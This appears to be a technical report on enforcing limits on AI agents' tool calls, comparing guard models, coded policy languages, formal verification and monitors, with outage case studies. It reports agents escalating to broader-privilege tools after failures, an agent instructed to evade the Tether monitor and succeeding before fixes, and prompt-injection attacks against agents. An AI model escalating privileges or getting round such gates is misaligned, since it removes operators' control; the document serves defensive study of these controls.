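A shield can act before a violation is close. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, and a speed limit alone wouldn't make it do so. The shield either gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or checks the controller's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. Either way, it forbids only actions that could endanger safety.

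The guarantee depends on the simplified model covering everything the surroundings can do. Engineers can often write such a model for a valve, but it is much harder for an online shop, whose traffic depends on its customers and whose services depend on other companies. A shop's gate will therefore usually check less far ahead than a shield.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of keeping a controller to safe actions:

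- Masking lets the controller choose only from safe actions, much as constrained generation does for a language model.
- Replacement swaps an unsafe action for some safe one, either drawn at random or supplied by a simple backup controller.
- Projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, as clipping does.

The three methods were tested on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a drone steady, with five learning algorithms and ten random starts for each. All three prevented every violation, while controllers without protection still broke the limits after training had settled. On the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least.

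Projection caused two practical problems. Small rounding errors sometimes left the software unable to find any valid action, so it needed a fallback. The nearest safe action also usually lies at the edge of the safe set, which leaves few safe options at the next step. After several bad proposals in a row, almost none remained. The shop would have the second problem too, because clipping 120 replicas to 20 would still use every connection its database accepts.

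Krasowski and colleagues also found that training went better when the controller lost some reward each time the safety check intervened. The closest equivalent for a language-model agent is a refusal message, but the agent can use it only during the current job, and it doesn't change the model.

The ranking of the three methods may not carry over to language-model agents. Both tasks were small, and random replacements probably helped because they made the controllers explore while learning. A working shop can't use a random number of replicas. A fixed backup action is closer to what it could use, and did better than random ones in an energy-management study that Krasowski and colleagues cite. The problem with edges is more general, because it comes from the geometry of the safe set and not from how the controller learns.

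### Rules in the prompt, in a guard model or in code

An operator can state a limit in the agent's prompt, give it to a second model that judges each call, or write it as code. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's AWS AI Labs compared the first two methods. They generated ten kinds of policies, such as limits on amounts, forbidden hours and a rule that users may open only their own records. They then wrote requests that would lead an agent to break a policy, and an equal number of harmless ones.

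In every violation, the agent used a tool it had permission to use, but with the wrong arguments, on the wrong object or in the wrong circumstances. A list of permitted tools would have stopped none of them, which makes the test unusually relevant to approved parameter ranges.

The table gives results for the main test set of 1,070 cases. Claude Sonnet 5 was the agent throughout.

| Where the policy was | Violation went through | Harmless request refused or blocked |
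|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 98.5% | 0% |
| In the agent's prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| With a guard model, GPT-6-luna | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| With a guard model, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| With a guard model trained for the task, Qwen3-14B | 8.2% | 7.5% |

The prompt cut violations from nearly all cases to about one in seven. With the policy moved to a separate guard model, GPT-6-luna let through slightly more violations than the prompt did and blocked about 70% more harmless requests. The trained guard let through 44% fewer violations than the prompt and also blocked fewer harmless requests. These rates are for requests designed to cause violations, so ordinary use should produce far fewer violations.

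The guards could pass a call, mark it for monitoring, ask for verification, suggest a change or block it, but only blocking stopped it from running. Before training, Qwen3-14B flagged 96.7% of violating calls for verification, change or blocking, yet violations went through in 19.6% of the relevant cases. Ramnauth and colleagues draw the same distinction between detecting a violation and preventing one. An operator who relies on flags has to make sure the action waits until someone responds.

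The trained guard did much worse on VIOLA, a different benchmark with longer jobs done by teams of agents. It let violations through in 18.8% of the jobs that contained them and blocked at least one call in 12 of the 18 harmless jobs. The sample of harmless jobs is small, and a job of about 15 calls gives a guard many chances to raise a false alarm. Still, the result suggests that operators need to test a guard on their own systems.

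Shang and colleagues recommend a guard model for policies that exist only as ordinary text, and say that operators can use coded checks directly where they have them. They did not compare their guards with complete coded checks. A limit of 20 replicas needs only a comparison of two numbers, which gives the same answer every time. Using a guard model for it would add a risk of error for no benefit. Guard models are more useful for rules that are hard to code, such as "don't contact customers about sensitive matters".

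Progent shows how rules in code work. Each rule names a tool, permits or forbids it, and sets conditions on the arguments. In slightly simplified form, the shop's rules for scaling checkout might be:

```
forbid scale when replicas = 0
allow  scale when service = "checkout"
              and environment = "production"
              and 4 <= replicas and replicas <= 20
```

When the agent proposes a call, Progent checks the rules for that tool, starting with the "forbid" rules, and applies the first rule whose conditions hold. If no rule applies, it blocks the call. A request for 120 replicas matches neither rule, so Progent blocks it.

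Most users won't write such rules for every job, so Progent has a language model write them from the user's request and update them as the agent learns more. A separate program logically compares the old and new rules after each update. An update that adds any permissions needs approval, while one that only removes them takes effect immediately.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without protection and 1.0% with Progent. The agent still completed its assigned tasks about as often. On the ASB benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the researchers automatically approved every added permission to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules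 on AgentDojo, the rate fell to zero, and only 6% of rule updates needed approval.

A simpler defence in the same comparison removed tools that the job didn't seem to need, without checking arguments. It stopped fewer attacks and blocked more legitimate work, which is good evidence for checking arguments as well as tool names.

Progent's results probably overstate how well such rules would catch an agent's own mistakes. An injected instruction often involves something unrelated to the job, such as emailing the user's inbox to a stranger. A mistaken call looks much more like the correct one, and most of Progent's failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions resembled harmless ones. A language model writing the shop's rules might also miss the limit of 20, because that number came from a load test.

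Progent's conditions can also use only a call's own arguments and fixed values. The shop's rule that replicas times memory must not exceed 96 GB depends on the current memory size, which `scale` doesn't receive. Someone would have to write it into the rule and update it after every change, or use a gate that reads the live system.

### When a broader tool is within reach

Agents often have several tools that could do the same job, some with far more power than others. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested which ones agents choose. They wrote 544 scenarios, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones, and checked that any of the six could complete the task. When an agent tried a narrow tool, the call could fail with a temporary fault unrelated to permissions, such as a connection error.

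Six of the eleven models used a broad tool before trying every narrow one in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Models did this more often after failures. GPT-5.2, for example, chose a broad tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The models were most likely to pick tools that gave administrator rights or skipped a validation or approval step.

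The measure is somewhat strict, because an agent has some reason to try another kind of tool after two narrow ones fail, and it can't predict that the third narrow tool would be enough. But the PocketOS deletion also began with an obstacle during a routine job.

Yang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, barely transferred. It lowered the use of broad tools from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and raised it from 50.4% to 60.7% in another, although both became much better at refusing harmful requests.
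- Instructions in the prompt to prefer narrow tools and retry before escalating did help, but less so once the narrow tools started to fail.
- Training aimed at this habit worked best. The researchers showed models good examples, then rewarded them for finishing with narrow tools and penalised early escalation. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0% with almost no loss of general ability.

Even after the most successful remedy, Qwen3-8B chose a broader tool than it needed in more than a quarter of scenarios. An operator can avoid the problem more reliably by withholding the broad tool or requiring approval for every call to it.

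The study also suggests that an agent may mistake the gate's refusal for a tool failure and try a broader tool instead. If the shop's gate refuses 120 replicas and the agent also has a general command line, the agent may try to scale checkout from there. The refusal should therefore state that a rule blocked the request, and the same limit has to apply to the command line.

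## Writing the rules and testing them for errors

A gate enforces a rule even when the rule is wrong, so engineers often keep the rules as code, in text files that people can review and software can test. Language models now draft some of these files, and other programs check the drafts for mistakes.

### Rules as code

Cedar is an open-source language for such rules from Amazon's cloud company, AWS. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a rule has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope (who acts, which action and on what) and a condition, which can refer to the tool's arguments. In simplified form, part of the online shop's rule set might be:

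```
1  permit scale   when service = "checkout" and environment = "production"
                  and 4 <= replicas and replicas <= 20
2  forbid scale   when replicas * memory_per_replica > 96
3  permit deploy  when environment = "production"
                  and (has_approval(build) or build = previous_build)
4  forbid deploy  when environment = "production" and release_freeze
                  unless build = previous_build
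```

The agent supplies the service, environment and number of replicas. The gate looks up everything else in the live system.

Like Progent, the gate that Shi and colleagues built, Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides every permission:

| Request | Permitted by | Forbidden by | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `scale(search, production, 12)`, 4 GB per replica | None | None | Refuse |
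| `scale(checkout, production, 20)`, 8 GB per replica | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Refuse |
| `deploy(2.4.1, production)`, approved, during a freeze | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Refuse |
| `deploy(2.4.0, production)`, the previous version, during a freeze | Rule 3 | None | Run |

Refusing the search request is a false denial, because the engineers simply forgot to write a rule for search.

With this precedence, the order of the rules doesn't matter, whereas in a language that applies the first matching rule, moving one line can change a decision. The drawback is that no permission can override a "forbid" rule, so rule 4 has to include its own exception in its last line. Without that exception, a freeze would also stop the agent from withdrawing a bad release.

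Plain Cedar can't express a stateful rule such as "no more than two changes in ten minutes". AWS offers a compatible language, Dogwood, whose conditions can depend on what happened earlier in the same session. A limit shared by several agents would still need a log that covers all their sessions.

Another common choice is Rego, the language of a rule engine called Open Policy Agent. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) lists Kubernetes and Terraform among the projects that work with this engine, so the shop could write its admission policy and its plan check in one language. That would make auditing easier because one agent framework's tools can't audit a rule written for another, as Steinder and Franke point out.

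Version control records who changed a rule, when and why, and lets a second person review the change before it takes effect. The engineers should also store test requests with their expected verdicts. For rule 1, they would test 3, 4, 20 and 21 replicas. If someone writes `replicas < 20` by mistake, the test with 20 replicas fails before the rule reaches the gate.

### Rules drafted by language models

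Many people who know what an agent should be allowed to do don't write code, so AWS sells a service that turns plain-English rules into Cedar policies and applies them to an agent's tool calls. The service has been generally available since March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

In an example from AWS, a sentence that allows refunds of "less than $500" becomes the condition `amount < 500`. AWS says its service checks each draft rule against the tool's schema, then uses automated reasoning to look for rules that are too permissive, too strict or impossible to satisfy. These checks can flag a rule that permits everything, but they can't detect that a limit of 200 replicas should have been 20.

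*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) examines the mistakes that remain when a model has to write rules in a strict format. Every complete output compiled, but 31 outputs misstated the original sentence. A check that translates each rule back into English and compares it with the original found 26 of these, or 24 when a different model made the comparison. The incorrect rules it missed had dropped a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording.

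For the shop, such a mistake might be a rule that omits "in production" or names search instead of checkout. A reviewer should therefore compare every condition, name and number with the source sentence, even if the rule reads well.

Letting the agent's own model write the rules also creates a security problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated prompt could then give the agent more authority. One remedy is for the user to approve the rules. In *Trident* (2026), a model writes the rules before the agent reads any untrusted content, and a later amendment takes effect only after the user confirms the exact text that the software checked.

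### How ActGov tests a draft

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, go further by searching for a counterexample before the rules go live:

1. A language model reads the tool descriptions, records of normal jobs and records of attacks, and proposes rules. It may use an attack record to remove permissions but never to grant them.
2. The rules refer only to a fixed list of facts, each with a limited set of values. One fact is whether an action sends data outside the organisation. Another is whether an argument came from the user or from untrusted content.
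3. Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, looks for a case that the rules allow but a safety property prohibits.
4. If Z3 finds such a case, the model revises the rules and the search starts again.
5. When no such case remains, an administrator reviews the rules. The gate then uses this fixed version.

The question put to Z3 in step 3 is whether the following statement can be true:

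∃ r, v: Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

Here r is a combination of facts and v is a verdict. Domain(r) means the combination is possible, P(r, v) means the rules give that verdict, and ¬A(r, v) means the verdict breaks the safety property.

Suppose the shop wants its agent to try new versions on a few customers without waiting for approval. It already has a rule for widening a release, and a model drafts a second rule for trials:

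- **Widening:** the agent may increase the share of customers on any version that is already live and has shown no rise in errors for ten minutes.
- **Trial:** the agent may give up to 5% of customers any version that has passed its tests.

The safety property is that no version reaches more than 5% of customers without a person's approval. Both rules look reasonable. The trial rule never goes above 5%, and the widening rule was safe as long as every live version had approval. But Z3 could return this case:

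| Fact | Value |
|---|---|
| Version passed its tests | Yes |
| A person approved it | No |
| Errors have stayed level for ten minutes | Yes |
| Share of customers now | 5% |
| Proposed share | 100% |

The widening rule permits this request, so the agent could release an unapproved version to every customer in two calls, ten minutes apart, without breaking either rule.

The fix is to require approval in the widening rule too. The trial rule never permits a share above 5%, and the widening rule now permits one only with approval, so Z3 finds no counterexample.

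With whole percentages, these five facts have 2 × 2 × 2 × 101 × 101 = 81,608 combinations. The original rules break the property in 9,880 of them, about 12%, so a few dozen random tests would probably have found the gap too. Z3 is more useful after the fix, because it shows that no bad case remains. A simple program could also check all 81,608 combinations, but 40 yes/no facts would have about a trillion, and Z3 can often check the property without trying each one.

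The result depends on an accurate description of which cases are possible. If the engineers had specified in Z3 that every live version has approval, which was true before they added the trial rule, Z3 would not have found the gap.

ActGov doesn't run Z3 while the agent works, so the search adds no delay. *FAVA* (2026) instead uses a solver during the job to decide whether to authorise an action, and to decide again when new facts appear.

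Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov against prompt injection with four models. They used AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, whose tasks often require the agent to find its next target in outside content.

| Benchmark | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, ActGov | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, ActGov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | 3.6–11.1% | 0.4–0.7% | 46.7–76.7% | 43.3–66.7% |
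| AgentDojo | 3.1–6.9% | 0% | 65.3–87.8% | 61.2–75.5% |

The completion figures are for runs without an attack. On AgentDyn, agents completed far more tasks under ActGov than under Progent, where they completed 3.3% to 21.7%. However, ActGov had learned its rules from half of the benchmark's attack cases. Each case pairs a user's task with an attack, so the same task could appear in both halves with different attacks. On AgentDojo with DeepSeek-v4-pro, agents completed 81.6% of tasks under Progent and 75.5% under ActGov, though 0.8% of attacks succeeded under Progent.

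ActGov's rules transferred poorly to new tasks. DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10.0% of AgentDyn tasks with rules learned from AgentDojo, compared with 60.0% with rules learned from AgentDyn. No attacks succeeded, because the gate refused most things it didn't recognise. The search for counterexamples can reveal this problem only if someone also writes down what the rules must allow.

For the main results, GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds with human review. Other models drafted rules in five rounds, without review and with less data. Under these rules, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 28.3% to 53.3% of AgentDyn tasks, and attacks still succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases. Poorer drafting therefore mainly caused more false denials.

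### VeriGuard and what a proof covers

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, apply a similar idea to ordinary program code. A language model turns a safety request into a Python function that allows or refuses an action, together with conditions that the function must meet. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or chooses its own assumptions if no user is available. It then generates and runs tests. Finally, a program called Nagini tries to prove that

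{C_pre} p {C_post}

The proof must show that if the conditions C_pre hold before the function p runs, the conditions C_post will hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and tries again, up to a set number of attempts.

On the ASB benchmark, an average of 49.9% to 63.7% of attacks succeeded against four undefended models, and none succeeded with VeriGuard. A guard model also stopped every attack, but agents completed fewer tasks with it (40.2% to 68.3%) than with VeriGuard (57.1% to 85.1%).

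It is unclear how much of this came from the proofs. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the attack success rate fell to zero before they added the proof. When VeriGuard responded to a violation only by warning the agent and asking for a new plan, 11.9% of attacks succeeded. When it also halted the offending tool call, none did, and the agent completed slightly more tasks.

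VeriGuard made more mistakes on Mind2Web-SC, a set of web tasks with rules about what each user may do. It caught 99% to 100% of forbidden actions, but 5% to 9% of its refusals were wrong. Where the proof succeeded, these errors must come from something the proof doesn't cover.

A proof of this kind shows that the rules meet a written specification, but the specification may be wrong. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the user checking that the generated conditions match the user's intent. A proof that the shop's rules never allow more than 20 replicas of checkout stays correct even if a new version has lowered the safe maximum to 13.

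A proof also doesn't show that the rules receive accurate facts. VeriGuard uses a language model to extract the function's arguments from the agent's text. In one example from VeriGuard's instructions to the model, the agent's text is a request to email "Dona Jhonson" with no address given, yet the expected output is `dona@example.com`. If her real address is outside the company, a correct rule against emailing outsiders would check the wrong address and let the message through.

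ActGov has a similar weakness because it uses a model to determine whether some arguments came from a trusted source. The shop's gate, however, can read `replicas = 120` directly from the tool call. Proofs are therefore more reliable for approved ranges than for rules that depend on what a text means.

The software that applies the rules can have faults too. Cedar's developers wrote a mathematical model of the language in Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs, and compare its results with the working engine's on random requests. These tests provide good evidence that the engine is correct, but they don't cover every possible request. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) concludes that such methods change where trust is placed but don't eliminate the need for it.

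### When the checking software fails

Software meant to check changes or requests has caused serious outages at large operators, or failed to prevent them. None of the following cases involved an AI agent, but an agent's gate could fail in similar ways.

On 4 October 2021, a routine maintenance command meant only to assess the network's capacity disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from one another. Facebook had a tool that audited such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one (Facebook, 2021). The company gave no further details when Communications of the ACM asked about the tool. The outage also disabled many of the systems engineers would have used for repairs, so they had to travel to the data centres. Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, puts the outage at about six hours.

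The shop's engineers similarly need a way to change checkout when the gate is down, and the agent must not have access to that method.

The security company CrowdStrike sends frequent updates to a program on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed Windows machines. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the update passed its checks:

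1. The validator assumed that the program would compare each update with 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20.
2. In the tests and in earlier updates, the 21st field accepted any value, so the program never looked for the missing data.
3. The July update required a specific value in that field. The program tried to read data that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

According to its preliminary review, CrowdStrike released the update partly because it trusted the validator and because earlier updates had worked. It took until 29 July to get about 99% of the affected program's installations back online. CrowdStrike now tests every field with specific values, runs each new update in the program that will use it, and releases updates in stages.

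The shop could make the same mistake if its validator treated the memory per replica as always available to the gate. Rule 2 would pass validation and then fail in use. ActGov reduces this risk by using the same list of facts for the solver and the gate.

Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, which checks permissions and usage limits for requests to Google's services. Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes two changes. On 29 May, Google added a new check and released the code region by region. Nothing failed at first because no existing policy used the new code. On 12 June, a policy change with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

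Google's engineers had prepared a switch to turn off the faulty part and finished applying it everywhere within 40 minutes. One large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover because the restarting programs overloaded a database. Google had released the code in stages, but not the policy that triggered the fault.

Google plans to make Service Control "fail open", meaning that requests still go through if a check breaks. This makes sense for a service that millions of legitimate users depend on, but it would be dangerous for an agent's gate, because any fault would remove the agent's limits. The shop's gate should refuse new actions when it fails, since checkout can usually keep running on its current settings while an engineer takes over.

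People can also bypass a check that works. On 9 October 2025, Azure Front Door, which delivers web traffic for Microsoft's cloud customers, had an outage. Its protection system had initially blocked some faulty data, but a manual clean-up bypassed it and the data spread beyond the test sites. In another outage that month, a software defect let deployments skip safety validation, as InfoQ (2025) reported.

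Safety software for AI has caused an outage too. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change to the filter that supports all of Google's Gemini models led to almost two hours of errors. Google Cloud (2026) responded by adding mandatory validation checkpoints to its release process.

### Releasing new limits in stages

A change to an agent's limits should go through a staged release, even if it alters only one number. A blank upper limit, for example, might make the gate crash, refuse every request or allow any number of replicas, depending on how the software handles blank values.

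The shop could first run last month's proposed actions through the old and new rule sets and have a person review every action that gets different verdicts. Next, it could check live requests against the new rules without enforcing the results. AWS's service has a LOG_ONLY mode for this, which AWS recommends for testing. The old rules must stay in force during this trial, because otherwise nothing restricts the agent. The engineers could then apply the new rules to one service, watch for errors and false denials, and extend the rules gradually while keeping the old version ready to restore.

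Urgent restrictions are harder to stage. If an attacker takes over the agent, the shop can't spend a week testing a rule that removes the agent's access to production. It should instead prepare a switch that stops all of the agent's changes, and test it regularly.

Staging works best for faults that cause visible trouble. If a new rule set permits 200 replicas instead of 20, the gate doesn't crash and nobody complains about refusals, so the release looks healthy until the agent makes a mistake. At each stage, the engineers should therefore send the gate requests it must refuse, such as 21 replicas of checkout or the deletion of the production database. They should disconnect the real tools first, in case the gate allows one of these requests.

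## Harm from actions that stay within the limits

An agent can do harm even when all its actions stay within the limits and the gate works correctly. Checks on individual calls can miss damage that builds up over many calls, a change in the system between the check and the action, an effect that the arguments don't show, or a permitted value that an attacker chose. A coupled constraint, such as the online shop's limit on replicas times memory, doesn't solve these problems, because it also describes the system at one moment.

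### Many small steps

Suppose the shop's agent can reduce the computing capacity of the search service, and the rule set permits cuts of up to 10% to save money at quiet times. Each cut applies to what is left, so ten permitted cuts leave

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

or 35% of the original capacity. A fixed minimum would stop the decline eventually, but a minimum that suits three in the morning may be far too low at noon.

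In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 716 tasks in realistic software projects and judged each run by its full sequence of actions and the final state. Even the best-performing model had a rate of harmful safety violations above 54%. That figure includes single dangerous commands as well as harmful sequences. The researchers also built hazards into the tasks, so the rate should be lower in ordinary work.

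The remedy is a stateful rule, which takes earlier actions into account:

```
forbid reduce_capacity
  when the service's cuts in the past 24 hours,
       including this one, add up to more than 20%
```

The first two cuts pass and leave 81% of capacity. The gate refuses the third.

This rule ignores increases. If the agent cuts 10%, restores it and cuts 10% again, it has used its whole allowance while the service still has 90% of its capacity. A better rule compares the proposed capacity with the highest level of the past day:

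C_new ≥ 0.8 × max(C over the past 24 hours)

The gate then needs a record of the capacity itself, which also includes cuts made by engineers and other agents. But both rules cover only the past day. An agent that makes two cuts every 24 hours still brings capacity down to 35% on the fifth day, so the shop also needs a fixed minimum.

AWS's Dogwood, introduced in August 2026, can apply the first of these rules because it can add up amounts from earlier events. Plain Cedar doesn't keep track of earlier events, which makes its rules easier to audit and analyse (InfoQ, 2026).

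AWS's *Temporal policies* lists some restrictions. Each condition can cover at most the past 24 hours, and only within one session. The caller supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts the count at zero. An agent that could choose its own identifier could keep starting sessions and make two cuts in each, so software outside the agent should assign it. Adding or changing a temporal rule also ends the open sessions, so an engineer who tightens a limit during a sale would erase the record of the cuts the agent has already made.

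Conventional automation needs such limits too. During an AWS outage in October 2025, health checks failed on working equipment because network settings had not yet reached new machines. Automatic failover then took healthy capacity out of service. AWS decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer (which spreads traffic across machines) can remove when failed health checks trigger failover, according to its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

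### How Tether follows data through a sequence

Some harmful sequences depend on where data went, not on an amount. *Sapien* (2026) argues that an agent's next permitted action must depend on the data it has seen as well as on what it has done. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, apply this idea to agents that work through a command line. Their system, published in November, handles each command as follows:

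1. It runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds any outgoing network request.
2. It records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, send data and so on.
3. It translates these calls into eleven kinds of action, such as reading, copying, deleting or uploading.
4. It checks each action against the rules and the labels on the files involved.
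5. If every action passes, it makes the file changes real and sends the network requests. Otherwise it discards them.

Tether's labels record the effects of earlier actions. In the paper's example, a company's inventory is labelled "Sensitive" and a status report "Public". The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over it, and tries to upload the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows only the first because the copy changed the report's label to "Sensitive".

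Tether also keeps a label T for everything the agent has read. When the agent writes to a file f from its own working memory, the file's label σ(f) becomes the stricter of the two:

σ(f) ← max(σ(f), T)

Labels carry over each time a file is copied, so one rule covers a chain of copies of any length. Dogwood logs events but doesn't label files, so its rules must list each additional copy. But Tether can't yet count actions or limit their rate, so it couldn't enforce the shop's limit on capacity cuts.

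Sistla and colleagues wrote the rule language in Lean and proved general properties of it. For example, adding a permissive rule can't override a refusal, and a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. They also proved seven safety properties of the 24 rules used in their tests, including that data labelled "Secret" never leaves the local network. These proofs cover every sequence of permitted actions, however long, whereas ActGov's solver looked for a single request that breaks a safety property.

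The proofs start from the eleven kinds of action, so they don't show that Tether translates system calls into those actions correctly. The researchers tested the translation with randomly generated workflows and with an agent told to get around the monitor. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the researchers fixed gaps. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name.

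To measure the whole system, they replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks. They compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% (344 of 344) | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's rules as text | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The perfect score covers only runs whose actions Tether can model. Sistla and colleagues left out runs with background processes and database operations. They also judge that no formal monitor could catch the harm in 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other, because the harm lies in the meaning of the content, such as malicious code written into a file the agent is allowed to edit.

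Tether's rules were refined by testing them on benchmark runs, so it may do worse on unfamiliar work. Because the runs were recordings, the agents couldn't respond to a refusal by trying something else.

Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files, which many operators would want to stop. Another 17 were blocked because of commands such as searching every file, which opens secret files even if the agent never uses their contents. Blocked harmless runs would outnumber real attacks in most workplaces. If one run in 1,000 were an attack and these rates held, about 98% of the blocked runs would be harmless.

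### Checks that go out of date

The October 2025 outage at AWS began with a check that was correct when the software made it. A program was updating the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. According to AWS, it went wrong in four steps:

1. The program confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. A second program applied a much newer plan.
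3. The first program, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. A clean-up process deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the service in that region.

Connections to DynamoDB failed for almost three hours after an automated system acted on a check that was out of date. A gate that checks an agent's actions against its limits has the same weakness if the system can change between the check and the action.

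*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 credits when two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit. Each request passes when checked alone, but together they bring spending to 11. In a larger test, 256 requests competed for a budget with room for 50. Two systems that checked each request and then made the transfer as a separate step let about 80 through, with as many as 31 outdated approvals in a single trial.

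Peng's system, MasuGate, let through exactly 50. It checks the rule and makes the transfer in one protected step, and locks only the information the rule depends on, here the budget, so that unrelated work can continue. When a request has to wait for a person's approval, MasuGate can reserve the money or check again after the decision. Reserving the money spares the person from approving a request that can no longer go through, but it keeps others from using that money in the meantime.

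The guarantee holds only if every change to the budget goes through MasuGate. If the shop used MasuGate for the memory pool, an engineer who resized a service by hand would bypass it.

Refusing every action that relies on outdated information would also be a mistake. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (September 2026), Zheng, Long and colleagues tested this with sixteen operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file and granting a role. For each one, they changed the system just before the agent's action took effect. Some changes made the action unsafe, and others left it safe.

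A record's version number shows that the record changed, but not whether the change matters. For example, an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and proposes to put it into use. The snapshot's record is at version 17. The record would move to version 18 if someone updated an audit field, which would leave the snapshot valid, but also if the snapshot failed a new validation, which would make it wrong to use.

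The researchers compared several commit guards, which are checks at the moment an action takes effect. Each faced 3,520 scripted decisions on a real database:

| Guard | Unsafe actions, of all decisions | Harmless changes that caused a refusal | Safely completed, of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check first, then act separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Refuse if anything in the system changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
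| Refuse if the record's version changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Recheck the safety conditions while acting | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The separate check did no better than having no check because the researchers timed each change to fall between the check and the action. When changes arrived at random times, it let through at most 0.2% unsafe actions. A quick check just before acting therefore removes most of the risk, though the stronger version is justified for operations with serious consequences.

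Rechecking conditions catches only hazards that someone wrote a condition for. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, and rechecking let all five through. One was scaling a job after its pool had run out of quota. The version guard stopped three of them because those three changed the record it monitored. The shop could therefore recheck conditions for routine scaling and use version checks for rare, destructive operations, where an unnecessary refusal does little harm.

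Neither guard detected the exhausted quota, because it was stored in a different table. In a similar hazard, a file gains a new user just before it is deleted. Adding the missing condition was not enough to prevent this, because the deletion could still miss a change in progress. When both operations had to take the same lock first, none of 100 overlapping trials ended in an unsafe deletion. Sharing a lock is possible inside one database but harder when approvals are in one company's system and the servers are in another's. In the main test, permission checks in a separate service led to unsafe actions in 9.1% of decisions, because someone revoked the permission after the check.

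The gate also has to record the version itself. When the guard used the version number the agent wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe actions. Some models wrote a wrong number, which occasionally matched the record's new version. When the guard used the number the software recorded, the same requests led to no unsafe actions.

Informative refusals also reduced unsafe retries. When the agent was told only that the version had changed and then saw an outdated copy of the data, it retried the unsafe action in 48.2% of cases. When it was told which condition had failed and the current value, it did so in 1.6%.

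Zheng and colleagues chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes, so the completion rates don't predict how a real service would fare. The models were also small. The comparison between guards is more reliable, since every guard faced the same decisions.

### Commands whose text hides their effects

The gate can limit `scale(checkout, production, 12)` because each argument has a fixed meaning. If the agent has a general command line, the gate instead receives text such as `python tidy.py`. The effect of that command depends on the contents of `tidy.py`, which the agent may have just written, and on any files and web pages the script reads.

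Even a command that doesn't run a script can be misleading. `rm -r "$DIR"/*` deletes the contents of the folder that the variable `DIR` names, but if `DIR` is empty, it starts deleting at the top of the file system. Hu and colleagues describe an attack that puts malicious commands in a Makefile, a file of instructions for building a program, so a routine build command can run them.

A list of forbidden words doesn't solve this, because a program can delete a file without containing the word "delete". More generally, no checker can determine what every possible program will do by reading its text. A language model can make a good guess, but in the Tether tests Auto Mode failed to detect attacks hidden inside scripts, even when it had the full rules.

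Narrow, typed tools avoid most of the problem because engineers write and test the code that runs, and the agent supplies only a few values. For checkout, engineers can test all 17 permitted replica counts, plus 3 and 21, which are just outside the range. `scale` cannot delete a database, whatever whole number the agent supplies.

A tool can do more than its parameters suggest. `query(text)` has one argument, but the text may be a database command that deletes a table. `deploy(version, environment)` takes a short version number that stands for an entire program. A list of allowed versions limits which program the agent can deploy but not what that program does, so releases still need tests, approval and a gradual rollout.

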